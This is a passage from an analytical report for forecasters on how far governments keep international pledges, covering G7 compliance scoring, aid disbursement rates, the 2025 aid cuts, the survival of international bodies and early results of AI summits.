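| 2023 | To set up a working group for discussions on generative AI | End of 2023 | 100% |
| 2024 | To work to ensure that AI fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities at work | None | 94% |
| 2025 | To sustain investment in AI adoption programmes for smaller firms | None | 88% |
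| 2025 | To adopt AI to help build secure and affordable energy systems | None | 88% |

The three newer scores lower the average only to 91%. But seven promises are a small sample, and the G7 Research Group did not choose them at random. It scored 20 of the 469 promises from the 2024 summit, by its own count, and 20 of the 148 from 2025. Under its rulebook, staff should choose promises that represent the whole summit and cover a balance of subjects. They can also consider whether a government could comply within a year and whether reliable information is available, which may favour promises that governments can keep quickly and like to publicise.

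The totals somewhat exaggerate how much goes unchecked, because the group can count one sentence as several promises. When leaders promised in 2018 to involve women, underrepresented populations and marginalised people in AI, the group counted three promises.

Some of the promises the group left out would have been easier to check. In 2025 the leaders said they would publish a blueprint for AI adoption by smaller firms and a toolkit for organisations that use AI, and they told ministers to deliver a work plan on AI and energy before the end of the year. The group's director records that ministers produced the work plan in Toronto at the end of October, two months early. So leaving these promises out doesn't seem to hide failures, and it excluded at least one success, the work plan.

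The group's average score for all digital promises is uncertain because the published figures conflict. *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, a 2026 article by Scott, the group's legal director, counts 332 promises on digital technology, AI and quantum, and gives an average of 74% for the 22 that the group had assessed. But the lowest score it gives for any year is 72%, and it also gives 75% for 2018, 94% for 2024, 97% for 2023 and 100% for 2000. Even if each of those four years had only one scored promise and every other promise scored 72%, the average would be above 75%. It would be above 78% if the 22 include the six from 2025, which stood at 83% when Scott wrote the article. The article's figures for the eight members average 77%. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, most likely the 74%, so a forecaster should assume only that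 the average is somewhat above three-quarters.

### What counts as compliance

The rulebook doesn't require a government to have acted because of the summit. A government can earn full marks if it fulfils a promise by chance, or if it had already done everything it promised before the summit and doesn't go back on it. Money in a multi-year budget announced shortly before the summit can count too. A government can therefore score well by carrying on as it was.

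Public statements can also count towards compliance. The rulebook ranks actions from weakest to strongest, from an official publicly reaffirming the promise to new programmes and laws. For each promise, analysts write a scoring guide that determines how much credit a weak action gets, and some guides are very lenient.

In 2023 the leaders of the G20, a wider group that includes China, India and Brazil, promised to promote cooperation and "further discussions on international governance for AI". The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra 2024) gave all twenty members +1. Argentina's record included helping to organise a seminar on web accessibility and AI, hosting a regional conference and taking part in a UN General Assembly resolution. Because the Assembly adopted that resolution by consensus, any UN member could have claimed the same credit. Under the scoring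 guide, promoting something also did not have to involve a new initiative.

*Raising compliance with G20 commitments* explains that a promise must be measurable to qualify. A promise to join a discussion is measurable, since an analyst can see whether a government joined, but it would be very hard for a large country to break.

Guides for the G7's digital promises require more. For the 2024 promise on AI at work, a government needed at least four "strong actions", such as funding research on how AI will change jobs or setting up retraining schemes, according to Rudolph and MacKellar (2025), in *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*. Attending meetings counted as a weak action. But analysts still count actions without weighing their size. An older description of the method by the G7 Research Group reserved the top step, full implementation, for cases where the summit's goal was "substantially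 achieved".

Under the rulebook, when leaders promise money over several years, each member should provide its share for the year being scored. Analysts should look for proof that the money moved, but if they find none, they may count an announcement as long as they explain why the money is likely to follow. That would be like counting a pledge to the Green Climate Fund as a payment.

The one-year window also misses later failures. Suppose leaders promise to double a programme's funding in six years. Under the rulebook, growth of about 12% a year counts as on track, so a government that raises its share by 13% in the first year should get +1. It keeps that score even if it then freezes its funding. The group would normally score the promise again only if leaders repeated it at a later summit and staff chose it for checking.

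### Closing digital divides, from 75% to 94%

In 2024 the G7 leaders promised to work with developing countries and emerging economies "towards closing digital divides", including the one between men and women. The guide again required at least four strong actions and did not count purely domestic action.

By 20 December 2024, Germany, Britain, the United States and the EU had scored +1, while Canada, France, Italy and Japan had scored 0, for an average of +0.50, or 75% (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025, *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Interim Compliance Report*). By mid-May 2025, all but Italy had scored +1, which raised the average to +0.88, or 94%.

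The evidence for two of those three upgrades is thin. In the final report, Rudolph and MacKellar list 18 dated actions for Canada. Fourteen were domestic, such as broadband for Inuit communities and better mobile coverage along Canadian roads. Two more were G7 ministers' meetings, which the guide would class as weak. The other two were projects abroad, one for women entrepreneurs in the Caribbean and one for vocational training in Bangladesh. The guide required four strong actions.

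The evidence for France is even weaker. Seven of its ten listed actions were domestic, including video tutorials on French administrative tasks, and the other three were meetings or declarations. The only listed action after the interim cut-off was a survey of how French local authorities use digital technology. In their conclusion, the analysts also credit the AI summit that Paris hosted in February 2025, but their list does not include it.

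Both governments may have done more abroad than the analysts recorded, but neither seems to have met the standard for +1 on the evidence listed. If both had stayed at 0, the final score would have been 81%.

The guide defines "closing" the divide as reducing it to nil, but even under a strict reading, marks would depend on what a government did, not on how many people came online. Canada's two projects abroad were worth at most about C$15 million, and it would have received the same mark if they had been worth C$1 million or C$1 billion.

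### The group's defence

The group's main argument for its method is that it judges governments by what their leaders promised, not by what critics think the problem requires. If leaders promise only to hold discussions and then hold them, they have kept their word. It would be odd to mark them down for not solving the problem, since any fault lies in the promise. The group also wants data that can be compared across members, subjects and years. It has published reports annually since 1996, and nobody else has scored G7 promises for so long by a published method.

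The scoring can also be strict. If analysts search thoroughly and find no evidence either way, the member gets −1, which lowers the scores of governments that act quietly. Scores also vary, with the average across subjects falling from 92% for the 2024 summit to 80% for 2025. In the 2025 round the EU scored 95% and Japan 65%, and the United States got −1 on peace in the Middle East, pressure on Russia and help for countries in debt. A −1 is probably the most informative mark the group gives, because on most promises a government has to do nothing relevant or reverse course to get one.

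The rulebook also lists limits to its scoring method. Some promises take longer than a year to carry out, the three marks leave room for judgment, and the summit can't be assumed to have caused what governments did.

In March 2026 Kirton added a test of whether G7 promises had become less ambitious. A promise counts as ambitious if its verb commits governments to do more than before, as "adopt" and "promote" do, and as unambitious if it uses a verb like "continue" or "support". Of the 20 promises from 2025, 12 were ambitious and averaged 78% at the interim count. According to the rulebook, the other eight averaged 35%, which suggests that governments comply better with ambitious promises.

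Most of that difference arises because the method halves the scores of unambitious promises. Before the halving, those eight promises must have averaged about 70% to produce the overall interim score of 75%. Governments still did slightly better on ambitious promises, but by about 8 points instead of 43. Halving also lowers the overall score from 75% to 61%. Penalizing easy promises is reasonable, but the size of the penalty is arbitrary.

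The test doesn't separate vague promises from measurable ones either. "Promote" counts as an ambitious verb, and the 2025 promise to promote investment in quantum technology scored 100%. The lowest score that year, 31%, went to a promise to develop a roadmap setting out minimum standards for critical minerals markets. No member got +1 for it. Vague promises don't always score well, since one to foster a common understanding of cross-border repression got 56%. But a government has more ways to satisfy a vague promise than a promise to produce a specific document.

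### Which questions the scores can answer

The scores are good evidence of whether governments will do something about a subject. The group gave 84 final marks for the eight digital promises from the 2024 and 2025 G7 summits and the G20's 2023 promise on AI, and none was −1. A forecaster should be almost certain that Japan, for example, will take some visible step within a year to help smaller firms adopt AI, whether or not a summit promised it.

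These scores are also the right base rate for a question that resolves on the group's published figure. Final scores for those G7 digital promises ran from 88% to 100%. Interim scores in 2025 ran from 63% to 100%, so a forecaster needs to check whether the question uses the interim or final report.

Summit compliance scores are much less useful for predicting whether a named product will appear by a given date. The G7 promised both an AI and energy work plan and a minerals roadmap at the same summit. Ministers delivered the work plan early, while the roadmap scored worst of all. The scores cover only governments, so they exclude promises by companies, such as those AI developers made in Seoul in 2024.

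Forecasters should give compliance scores almost no weight when predicting how much money will be delivered. If the G7 promised $500 million for AI computing in Africa, a 92% compliance score on AI would be a reason to expect announcements, projects and meetings. To estimate how much of the $500 million would arrive, a forecaster would do better to start with what the same governments have paid into funds that publish their accounts.

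## What separates the pledges that are kept from those that are not?

Governments pay out most of the aid they have formally committed. Three statistical studies of the stage between firm written commitment and payment find mostly modest differences between donors and between recipients. A fourth study starts from the pledge itself, but its main results follow from how the calculation was set up. These studies therefore explain only part of why pledges fail, and the rest of the evidence comes from comparing individual funds and partnerships.

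### From commitment to payment

Matthew Odedokun's *Analysis of Deviations and Delays in Aid Disbursements* has the longest record, covering 22 donor governments from 1970 to 2000. Odedokun divided what each donor paid out by what it committed, averaging each year with the next to allow for delays. The abstract uses both "pledged" and "commitments" for this one measure. Because the measure starts from commitments, the results don't cover pledges that donors never turned into commitments.

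Donors paid out 86% of the dollars they committed over the period, but delays alone could produce a gap of about that size without any broken promises. If commitments grow by 7% a year and donors pay each one exactly two years later, payments in any year come to 87% of that year's commitments. For the 17 donors with the longest records, the annual ratio of payments to commitments averaged 96%. It rose from 89% in 1970–1980 to just over 100% in 1991–2000, which is possible because donors were still paying for earlier commitments.

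The rise is less encouraging than it looks because commitments and payments both shrank relative to donors' economies, and commitments shrank faster. A donor that signs fewer new agreements while still paying for old ones will appear to become more reliable.

*Promises kept, promises broken?* (Hudson, 2013) used regressions on data from 2002 to 2010 to estimate how quickly donors' commitments turned into payments. Donors met almost all of their commitments within two years, and the great majority immediately. But infrastructure commitments had very long lags, and donors will probably never fully meet their commitments in some sectors. Debt relief arrived almost at once, presumably because a donor can cancel a debt without building anything.

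Good averages over several years can hide serious short-term problems. Odedokun cites an estimate that quarterly aid receipts differed from the budgeted amount by 50% on average. In an extreme case, a British parliamentary inquiry found that the European Commission's average delay in paying committed money grew from 3 to 4.5 years in the late 1990s, and that the Commission had spent none of the €250 million allocated to rebuild Nicaragua after Hurricane Mitch. The inquiry blamed slow administration, but said the more basic mistake was allocating too much money for political reasons.

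### Which donors and recipients do better

The clearest result on donors is that tied aid, which the recipient must spend on goods from the donor's own country, has a higher payment rate. Odedokun's explanation is that exporters lobby for the release of money that will be spent on their goods. Donors that gave mostly grants paid out less, probably because a loan, unlike a grant, is a contract with obligations on both sides.

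The evidence that G7 countries pay out less is weaker than the abstract implies. The G7 effect is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level in any of the ten versions of the main equation. Only one of the two measures of checks and balances between government and parliament is significant at that level.

The state of a donor's economy was a poor guide to whether it kept its pledges. Donors with faster growth tended to pay less of what they had pledged, which Odedokun found puzzling, and budget surpluses made little difference. Aid was only 1.2% of donor governments' spending, so withholding it would do little to close a deficit.

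*Factors associated with the disbursements of development assistance for health* (Moitra, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021) also covers the recipients. It calculates the share of committed health aid that each country received in each year from 2002 to 2017, using donors' reports to the OECD and separate estimates by a research institute at the University of Washington. It also compares commitments with the foreign money that countries recorded spending, using WHO data. Each of the three comparisons has more than 1,000 records.

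In all three, less corrupt countries did better, but the difference was small. A country scoring 10 points higher on a 100-point index of perceived corruption received or spent 2 to 3 percentage points more of what donors had committed. Where administration took up more than 15% of the aid, the share paid out was 6 points lower. Where more than a quarter of the aid bypassed the government's own systems, countries spent 12 points more of the commitments, though this estimate is imprecise and combines two databases. The association with national income changed direction between databases. The researchers warn that these are associations, not causes.

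If aid that bypasses governments is easier to pay out, a high payment rate may have a drawback, because a government can't easily plan around aid that isn't in its budget. The share of aid that appears in recipient countries' budgets fell from 61% in 2018 to 41% in 2026, according to the OECD's *Making Development Co‑operation More Effective Progress Report 2026* (2026).

### A finding that is mostly arithmetic

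*Investigating donor fulfillment in global climate finance* (Nor, 2025) comes closest to addressing a forecaster's question about a new pledge. Nor analysed 522 records of contributions by 68 donors to climate funds from 2003 to 2023. Larger pledges were associated with lower fulfilment, and EU members had higher fulfilment than other donors.

The result on larger pledges is largely built in. Nor defined fulfilment as the amount deposited divided by the amount pledged, then used the logarithms of both amounts to predict it. Suppose a donor has deposited $80 million of a $100 million pledge, which is 80%. If the pledge had been $120 million and the deposit the same, fulfilment would be 67%. This would happen with any data, including random numbers. In logarithms the relationship is exact:

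log(deposit ÷ pledge) = log(deposit) − log(pledge)

A regression that predicted the logarithm of fulfilment would therefore give coefficients of exactly +1 for deposits and −1 for pledges, and explain all the variation. Because Nor's regression predicted the plain ratio, the fit is only approximate, but the coefficients are still almost equal and opposite, at +0.06 for deposits and −0.05 or −0.06 for pledges.

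Nor argues that pledges and deposits capture different sides of donor behaviour, and reports a test showing that the predictors overlap very little. But the outcome is calculated from those predictors, and a test for overlap between predictors can't detect that problem. The result is also odd because it implies a correlation of less than 0.4 between the logarithms of pledges and deposits, which would be close to 1 if most donors had paid most of what they pledged. Many of the records probably have little or no money deposited. Some may be recent pledges that were not yet due, and the model doesn't account for a pledge's age.

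The EU result is not reliable either. The model compares EU and non-EU donors that pledged and deposited the same amounts, and who must therefore have the same fulfilment rate. The EU coefficient can thus reflect only errors in the approximation. It is also small, at 2 to 3 percentage points, and is not significant at the 5% level in one of the three models. In another, which Nor describes as giving each donor its own baseline, the coefficient should have been impossible to estimate, because no donor's EU status changed during the period.

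The United States makes some of the largest pledges and has the worst record, so large pledges may be less reliable. But the other large donors to the Green Climate Fund's first round paid in full, which suggests that the problem is the donor rather than the size of the pledge.

### The features worth checking

The table gives a judgment of each feature, based on the statistical studies and on the funds and partnerships that publish their accounts.

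| Feature of the pledge | Effect on payment | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Signed agreement | Raises it | Strong |
| Money already in a budget | Raises it | Moderate |
| Regular fundraising round | Raises it | Moderate |
| One donor gives most of the money | Makes the total close to all or nothing | Strong |
| Change of government before payment | Lowers it | Strong for the United States, thin elsewhere |
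| Matching condition | Limits it to what others give | Strong, but from few cases |
| Conditions on the recipient | Delays it, or gives the donor a reason to stop | Mixed |
| Long deadline | More time to pay, but more chances to cancel | Moderate |
| Sales for the donor's own companies | Raises it | Moderate, from old data |

**Signed agreements.** The Global Fund's seventh round brought in nearly all the cash that donors had signed for. This must be partly because donors who intend to pay are quicker to sign. A signed contribution can still be cut, as Britain has since done with one to the Green Climate Fund.

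**Budgets.** Officials have their own reasons to spend money once it is in a budget. Odedokun quotes Ravi Kanbur, who represented the World Bank in Ghana when the government broke a loan condition in the early 1990s. Other donors pressed him to release the money anyway, some because they feared trouble in their own agencies if they did not spend their budgets within the year. Money that parliament has yet to approve is much less safe. After the 2008 recession, parliaments cut aid budgets and agencies had to withdraw pledges, according to AidData's *Foreign aid's commitment problem*.

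Forster (2026) reports in *Donors promise new partnerships; their data says otherwise* that the biggest donors now publish less about their future plans, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the money is there. Forster works for Publish What You Fund, which campaigns for aid transparency and ranks donors on it.

Britain's latest pledge to the Global Fund was 15% smaller than its previous one, while Britain's total aid was on course to fall by 38% in real terms between 2023 and 2026, according to Welch and Laub. The first figure is not adjusted for inflation, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that regular, scheduled pledging rounds give a fund some protection from cuts.

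When one donor dominates a fund, the amount delivered depends largely on whether that donor pays. Suppose one government provides two-thirds of a fund's pledges and has a 50% chance of paying, while the other donors reliably pay 95%. The fund will receive 65% of its pledges on average, but the actual figure will be about 98% or 32%. The Pandemic Fund is in roughly this position, because one American pledge made up two-thirds of its 2024 total. The Marshall Islands and Micronesia are similarly exposed because the United States provides most of their aid, according to the OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026).

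The latest American pledges to the Green Climate Fund and Gavi both failed because the administration changed. Britain also changed government between its 2023 pledge to the Green Climate Fund and the cut in 2026, but two countries are too few to show how much this matters for donors in general. Forecasters should compare the payment schedule with the election calendar and treat instalments due after an election separately.

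Matching conditions make one donor's shortfall worse. Until other donors have fully matched the American pledge to the Global Fund, each dollar that one of them withholds costs it $1.50, because the fund also loses 50 cents of American money. Forecasters can calculate this effect in advance.

Conditions on the recipient are much less predictable. Kanbur was under pressure to ignore a broken condition, but donors that don't want to pay can also interpret conditions very strictly. *Foreign Aid Withdrawals and Suspensions*, by Swedlund and O'Brien-Udry, gives the example of the EU suspending aid to Ethiopia's government in January 2021 over the war in Tigray. Moitra and colleagues suggest that donors may also hold back health aid when a recipient doesn't contribute its required share, but they did not test this.

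**Deadlines.** Aid is fairly predictable a year ahead. Beyond that, the information recipients get from donors has not improved, according to 2026 monitoring by the OECD and its partners, which draws on reports from 44 recipient governments and 93 donors and agencies. *Aid is shrinking* (Otterstedt and De Fraia, 2026) reports that in Zambia, on average, only a quarter of these donors and agencies shared their spending plans for the next three years. The OECD's *Walking the talk* found a significant amount of unplanned payments in an earlier monitoring round, so a country can receive about the right total without getting what donors promised it.

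A longer deadline gives slow donors time to catch up, especially on infrastructure. But every extra year brings another budget, and perhaps an election, so the first instalment of a five-year pledge is much more likely to be delivered than the last.

### What the 2025 aid cuts do to the old rates

Aid from rich countries fell from $215.1 billion in 2024 to $174.3 billion in 2025, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). After adjusting for inflation and exchange rates, the drop was 23.1%, the largest annual drop on record. The United States accounted for three-quarters of it.

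| Donor | Real change in aid, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| United States | −56.9% |
| Germany | −17.4% |
| France | −10.9% |
| Britain | −10.8% |
| EU members together | −9.8% |
| Japan | −5.6% |
| Canada | −2.3% |
| Norway | +1.7% |
| Sweden | +9.6% |

A rough comparison shows no sign that EU membership made donors more dependable. The OECD's figures imply that aid from all donors except the United States fell by between 8% and 9%, and EU members cut theirs by slightly more.

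Until 2025, rises and falls in individual donors' payments tended to cancel out. Odedokun found that virtually no two large donors had a similar pattern of payments, so one donor's late money could make up for another's shortfall. 2025 was the first year in which the five largest donors all cut their aid.

Forecasters relying on history would also have been too confident that total aid would hold up. Aid grew by 38% across the oil shocks of 1973–1979, and it kept growing through the debt crises of the 1980s and early in the 2008 financial crisis. In 2025 aid fell sharply even though donors' economies grew by 1.7%. The OECD calculates that aid would rise by 1.4% in 2026 if donors kept giving the same share of their national income, but it projects a further fall of 6.9%. By 2028 it projects that aid will be 9.9% below its 2025 level. These cuts are political choices that economic forecasts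 would not have predicted.

Most of the delivery rates available to forecasters predate the aid cuts. Hudson's data end in 2010 and the health study's in 2017. Donors paid for the Global Fund's sixth round while total aid was rising (by 33% between 2019 and 2023). These rates are probably too high for pledges made before 2025 that donors have yet to pay.

But lowering the old rates by 23% would be a mistake. The Global Fund's payment rate fell only from 92% to 86% between its sixth and seventh rounds, whereas a 23% cut would have brought it down to 71%. Governments seem to protect existing promises to established funds better than the rest of their aid budgets.

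A better approach is to use two rates, one for ordinary years and one for years of deep cuts, weighted by their likelihood. If a donor would pay 92% of a pledge in ordinary conditions and 60% during deep cuts, and the chance of deep cuts before the deadline is 25%, the expected share is 84% (0.75 × 92 + 0.25 × 60). The weights are a judgment, but to choose them the forecaster has to state how likely another year of cuts like 2025 is. For a pledge with several donors, the same scenario should apply to all of them, since they may well cut together again.

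The OECD warns that its projections may understate later cuts. Only 23 of 34 donors had answered its 2026 survey by June, and it assumed that donors that had neither answered nor made a public announcement would keep giving the same share of national income. The fall in 2025 was also larger than the OECD had projected a year earlier.

Official statistics may also make the next few years look better than they are, because the ratio of payments to commitments could rise again, as it did in the 1990s. International bodies can also keep paying out for a while after their income falls, which the OECD thinks is probably why their payments had held up so far. A forecaster who sees steady payments in 2026 should check how much new money donors have committed before concluding that the cuts did little damage.

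## How many new international bodies survive and do their job?

Payment rates for aid are a poor guide to whether a new international body will work, because governments are promising an institution as well as money. Once a body has opened, it will probably last, since roughly nine in ten intergovernmental organisations (bodies whose members are states) survive their first ten years. Whether they do their job is less certain. In the one large sample that measures this, about half were active and in line with their purpose in a typical year. Some bodies never open, even after governments have adopted a treaty to create them.

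### How long they last

The widest census covers 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. It includes only organisations with at least three member states, a permanent secretariat or headquarters, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of the 561 (39%) had ceased to exist.

The 39% covers organisations of very different ages, so it doesn't measure the risk facing a new one. Of the 561 organisations, 47 (8%) died within ten years of founding. The youngest date from 2005, so all of them had ten years in which to fail. About half of the 218 deaths came within 20 years, so the 20-year death rate is about 20%, or slightly more because the youngest organisations had not yet reached that age. The risk stays fairly high for the first three decades and levels off at around 50 years.

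The 8% is probably a little low, because an organisation that simply stopped meeting counted as dead only after ten years without activity. One that became inactive in 2008 would still have counted as alive in 2015.

However, the work of many dead organisations continued. Governments replaced 61 of them with successors and merged another 40 into other bodies. Only about a fifth of the 561 organisations ended completely, with no successor or merger. Anyone writing a forecasting question about survival therefore needs to state how it will count a case like the Global Partnership on AI, which moved into the OECD in 2024.

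Organisations with members from all over the world lasted longest. At any given age, European organisations were about seven times as likely to end as global ones, and African and American ones about six times as likely. Organisations with more members were also less likely to end, though this may be partly because successful organisations attract members. Technical and scientific organisations were much less likely to end than economic ones. The ITU, for example, which collects digital pledges today, was founded in 1865.

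Closures of international organisations also cluster in time, as aid cuts did in 2025. In the 1940s, 29% of existing organisations ended, compared with 5% in the 1980s and 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that some kinds of withdrawal make an organisation end sooner, but that the departure of a region's dominant power can prompt the remaining members to reform it.

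A body for technical cooperation, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization that China proposed in 2025, would belong to the group more likely to survive if it attracted members from every region. But an organisation can survive for decades without achieving much.

### Alive, dead or zombie

In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), the political scientist Julia Gray tried to measure how many of 70 economic organisations were doing something useful between 1948 and 2013. All aimed at free trade among their members, and all had a secretariat at some point, so the sample excludes trade agreements that exist only on paper.

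Gray judged each organisation every year on its activity, using mainly a yearbook that lists international organisations and their meetings. Gray also judged whether members traded as much with each other as a standard economic model predicted from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and any shared language, border or colonial past.

| State | What it took in a given year | Share |
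|---|---|---|
| Alive | At least one meeting, and trade at or above the prediction | 52% |
| Zombie | Some activity, but trade below the prediction | 38% |
| Dead | Missing from the yearbook, or listed as inactive | 10% |

The shares count each organisation once per year, so they describe a typical year rather than how organisations end up. Some organisations moved between categories. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade body founded in the late 1980s, stopped meeting in full in 1994 and met again in 2012, and Gray codes it as a zombie and then as alive again.

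The 10% figure for dead organisations is fairly reliable, but the split between alive and zombie is much less certain. A model fitted to trade between many pairs of countries will overestimate trade for roughly half of them and underestimate it for the rest, even if no organisation makes any difference. Among the active organisations, 58% (52 ÷ 90) beat the prediction, which isn't far from half. Gray also accepts that countries belong to several agreements at once, so nobody can tell which one raised their trade.

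However, Gray's scores agree closely with three earlier sets of ratings, two by other researchers and one from a survey of experts that Gray ran with a colleague, so they seem to measure something real. The trade test can underrate organizations as well as overrate them. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little in trade but turned to security in 1990, and many now consider its peacekeeping arrangements the most effective in Africa.

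Gray attributes the differences to staff, arguing that good officials prefer to work in pleasant cities and for organisations that let them make decisions. Gray estimated a city's appeal from the hardship pay that the US State Department gives employees for living there. Organisations in cities with high hardship pay were more often zombies or dead, and those whose officials had real powers were more often alive. Two African trade bodies with overlapping members show the contrast. One has its headquarters in Gaborone, which carries no hardship pay, and the other in Lusaka, where the supplement rose from 10% to 20% between 1997 and 2007. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations is one exception, as it counts as alive although its secretariat is in Jakarta, where the supplement is 25%. Still, the host city and the secretariat's powers are among the few relevant facts that a forecaster can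 often know before a body opens.

Gray has since become more generous to inactive bodies. *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026), a brief for the UN University, replaces "zombie" with "stagnation" and adds a category for organisations that are changing their role. A body that keeps meeting keeps its legal authority and contacts, so it can resume work when governments want it to. That is a reason not to abolish it, but it doesn't help anyone who was promised training or equipment by a certain year.

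### Do the treaties themselves work?

Many bodies exist to carry out a treaty, so they can also be judged by whether treaties achieve their aims. Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the largest study of this in 2022. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had quantified a treaty's effects, according to Hoffman in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 gave enough detail to pool their results, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, Poirier told Nautilus in *Do International Treaties Work?*.

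*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* (Poirier and Hoffman) reports that treaties on trade and finance consistently produced the effects governments intended, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security showed no measurable effect on average. In those five areas, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no difference. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement.

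This matters for technology bodies because they can seldom punish members. Rich countries have a duty to encourage technology transfer to the poorest countries, but it comes with little beyond reporting requirements, and reporting is one of the things that did not help.

The average result is easy to overstate. Failing to detect an effect doesn't show that there is none, and Poirier and Hoffman accept that researchers have studied many treaties too little. The 53 treaties are also a tiny, unrepresentative share of the more than 250,000 in existence. Some of the 53 are nearly impossible to evaluate. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, with increases in child labour among its apparent effects, but almost every country has ratified it, so few non-members remain for comparison.

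The effects were largest when researchers measured them from the signing of the treaty, much smaller from ratification, and absent from the date the treaty came into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating changes governments' behaviour more than the law does. Governments may just as well sign when they are already changing course. Both explanations are discouraging for a new body, which usually starts work only after the treaty is in force.

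Treaties negotiated in smaller groups did better, perhaps because a text that hundreds of delegations must accept ends up weaker, but organisations with more members last longer. A body open to everyone may therefore be likely to exist in 20 years but unlikely to change much.

Studies find that trade treaties work, but Gray finds that only half of trade organisations do. Both results can be right, because researchers mostly study prominent agreements such as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, whereas Gray's list includes small, little-known regional bodies.

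### From signature to a working office

Adopting a founding treaty settles little beyond its text. Governments then sign it, and each has to ratify it, which often requires a vote in parliament. The treaty comes into force once enough of them have ratified it, usually 15 for African Union treaties. Members can then appoint a head, choose a host city and agree a budget, and the head can hire staff. Any of these steps can stall, and a government that has ratified may still not pay its dues.

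The African Medicines Agency, which is meant to help the continent's countries regulate medicines together, shows how long a new international body can take to start work. The African Union adopted its treaty in February 2019 and the treaty came into force in late 2021, but the agency got its first director-general only in 2025. It has been operational since October 2025 and inaugurated its technical committees on 26 October 2026, according to allAfrica's *L'Agence africaine du médicament franchit une nouvelle étape* (2026). It took six years and eight months to open, and another year to set up the expert groups it needs for its work. More than half of that time came after the treaty was in force. By then 34 of the African Union's 55 members had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty* (2026).

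A forecaster asked in 2019 whether the agency would be working by 2022 should have said no, although nothing unusual had gone wrong. The African Union's *OAU/AU Treaties, Conventions, Protocols & Charters* gives the dates for nine treaties adopted between 1998 and 2014, each of which set up a new body within the union.

| Body | Adopted | In force | Years taken | Did it open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
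| African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights | 1998 | 2004 | 5.6 | Yes |
| Pan-African Parliament | 2001 | 2003 | 2.8 | Yes |
| African Energy Commission | 2001 | 2006 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Peace and Security Council | 2002 | 2003 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Court of Justice | 2003 | 2009 | 5.6 | No |
| African Court of Justice and Human Rights | 2008 | No date | – | No |
| African Investment Bank | 2009 | No date | – | No |
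| African Risk Capacity | 2012 | No date | – | Yes |
| African Monetary Fund | 2014 | No date | – | No |

Five of the nine treaties came into force and five of the nine bodies opened, but not the same five. The Court of Justice's treaty took effect, but the court never sat because governments had already decided to merge it with the human rights court. African Risk Capacity, which insures governments against drought, began work under provisional arrangements without full ratification. Entry into force is therefore a useful sign that a body will open, but a forecaster should check whether a question is about the treaty or the body. The list also needs checking, since it gives no date for the African Medicines Agency.

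Opening isn't the end of the wait either. The African Court gave its first judgment in 2009, eleven years after governments adopted its treaty.

### What the samples leave out

Gray's figures cover trade bodies, most of them regional, so they may be a poor guide to how a body for sharing technology would fare. The census also includes technical, security and social organisations, and it finds that technical ones are less likely to die. But nobody has counted the zombies among technical bodies, and an inactive organisation that nobody bothers to close counts as a survivor. Technical bodies' better odds of surviving therefore don't show that they have better than even odds of doing their job.

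Both samples also cover only bodies that governments founded directly by treaty or similar agreement. They leave out charities, foundations, and bodies created by the UN and other organisations, so neither includes the failed Digital Solidarity Fund. The excluded bodies are quicker to set up because they need no ratification. They may also be easier to close, but there are no comparable figures for them.

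A more serious bias works in the opposite direction, making new bodies look more likely to survive than they are. Both samples include only bodies that came into existence, so they leave out every plan that failed before then. In the African Union's list, four of the nine bodies with an adopted treaty (44%) never opened, whereas 8% of organisations in the census ended within ten years of founding. Nine cases from one continent are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and African governments may adopt more founding treaties than they can afford to carry out. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the risk of failure is highest before a body opens.

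If five in nine bodies open and about half of those do their job in a typical year, roughly 29% of adopted founding treaties lead to a working body (0.56 × 0.52). The figure should be lower for bodies that have only been announced, because the African Union's list starts with treaties that governments had already agreed. There is no register of proposals that never got as far as a text.

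## What have AI summits and new AI bodies delivered so far?

AI summits and new AI bodies have mostly held the meetings and published the reports they promised, but they have been much slower to provide funding. Current AI, a foundation that France launched with companies and charities in February 2025, announced $400 million at its launch and made its first grants, worth $3.2 million, in June 2026. The UN secretary-general's $3 billion Global Fund for AI was still a proposal in July 2026. Of the 20 AI companies that promised governments they would publish safety frameworks by February 2025, 12 did so by about that date. Many other promises are too recent to judge.

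### Meetings and reports

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a consensus resolution creating two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. The UN formally launched the Dialogue a month later, according to IISD's *UN drives global cooperation on AI governance*.

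In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members for three years, from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Guterres in *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence*. The United States voted against the appointments. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, and the Dialogue held its first meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, as planned.

Both bodies went from a resolution to a first result in about ten months, whereas the African Medicines Agency took more than six years to open. A General Assembly resolution needs no ratification, and the Dialogue could borrow staff from two existing UN agencies, ITU and UNESCO, which coordinated its first session.

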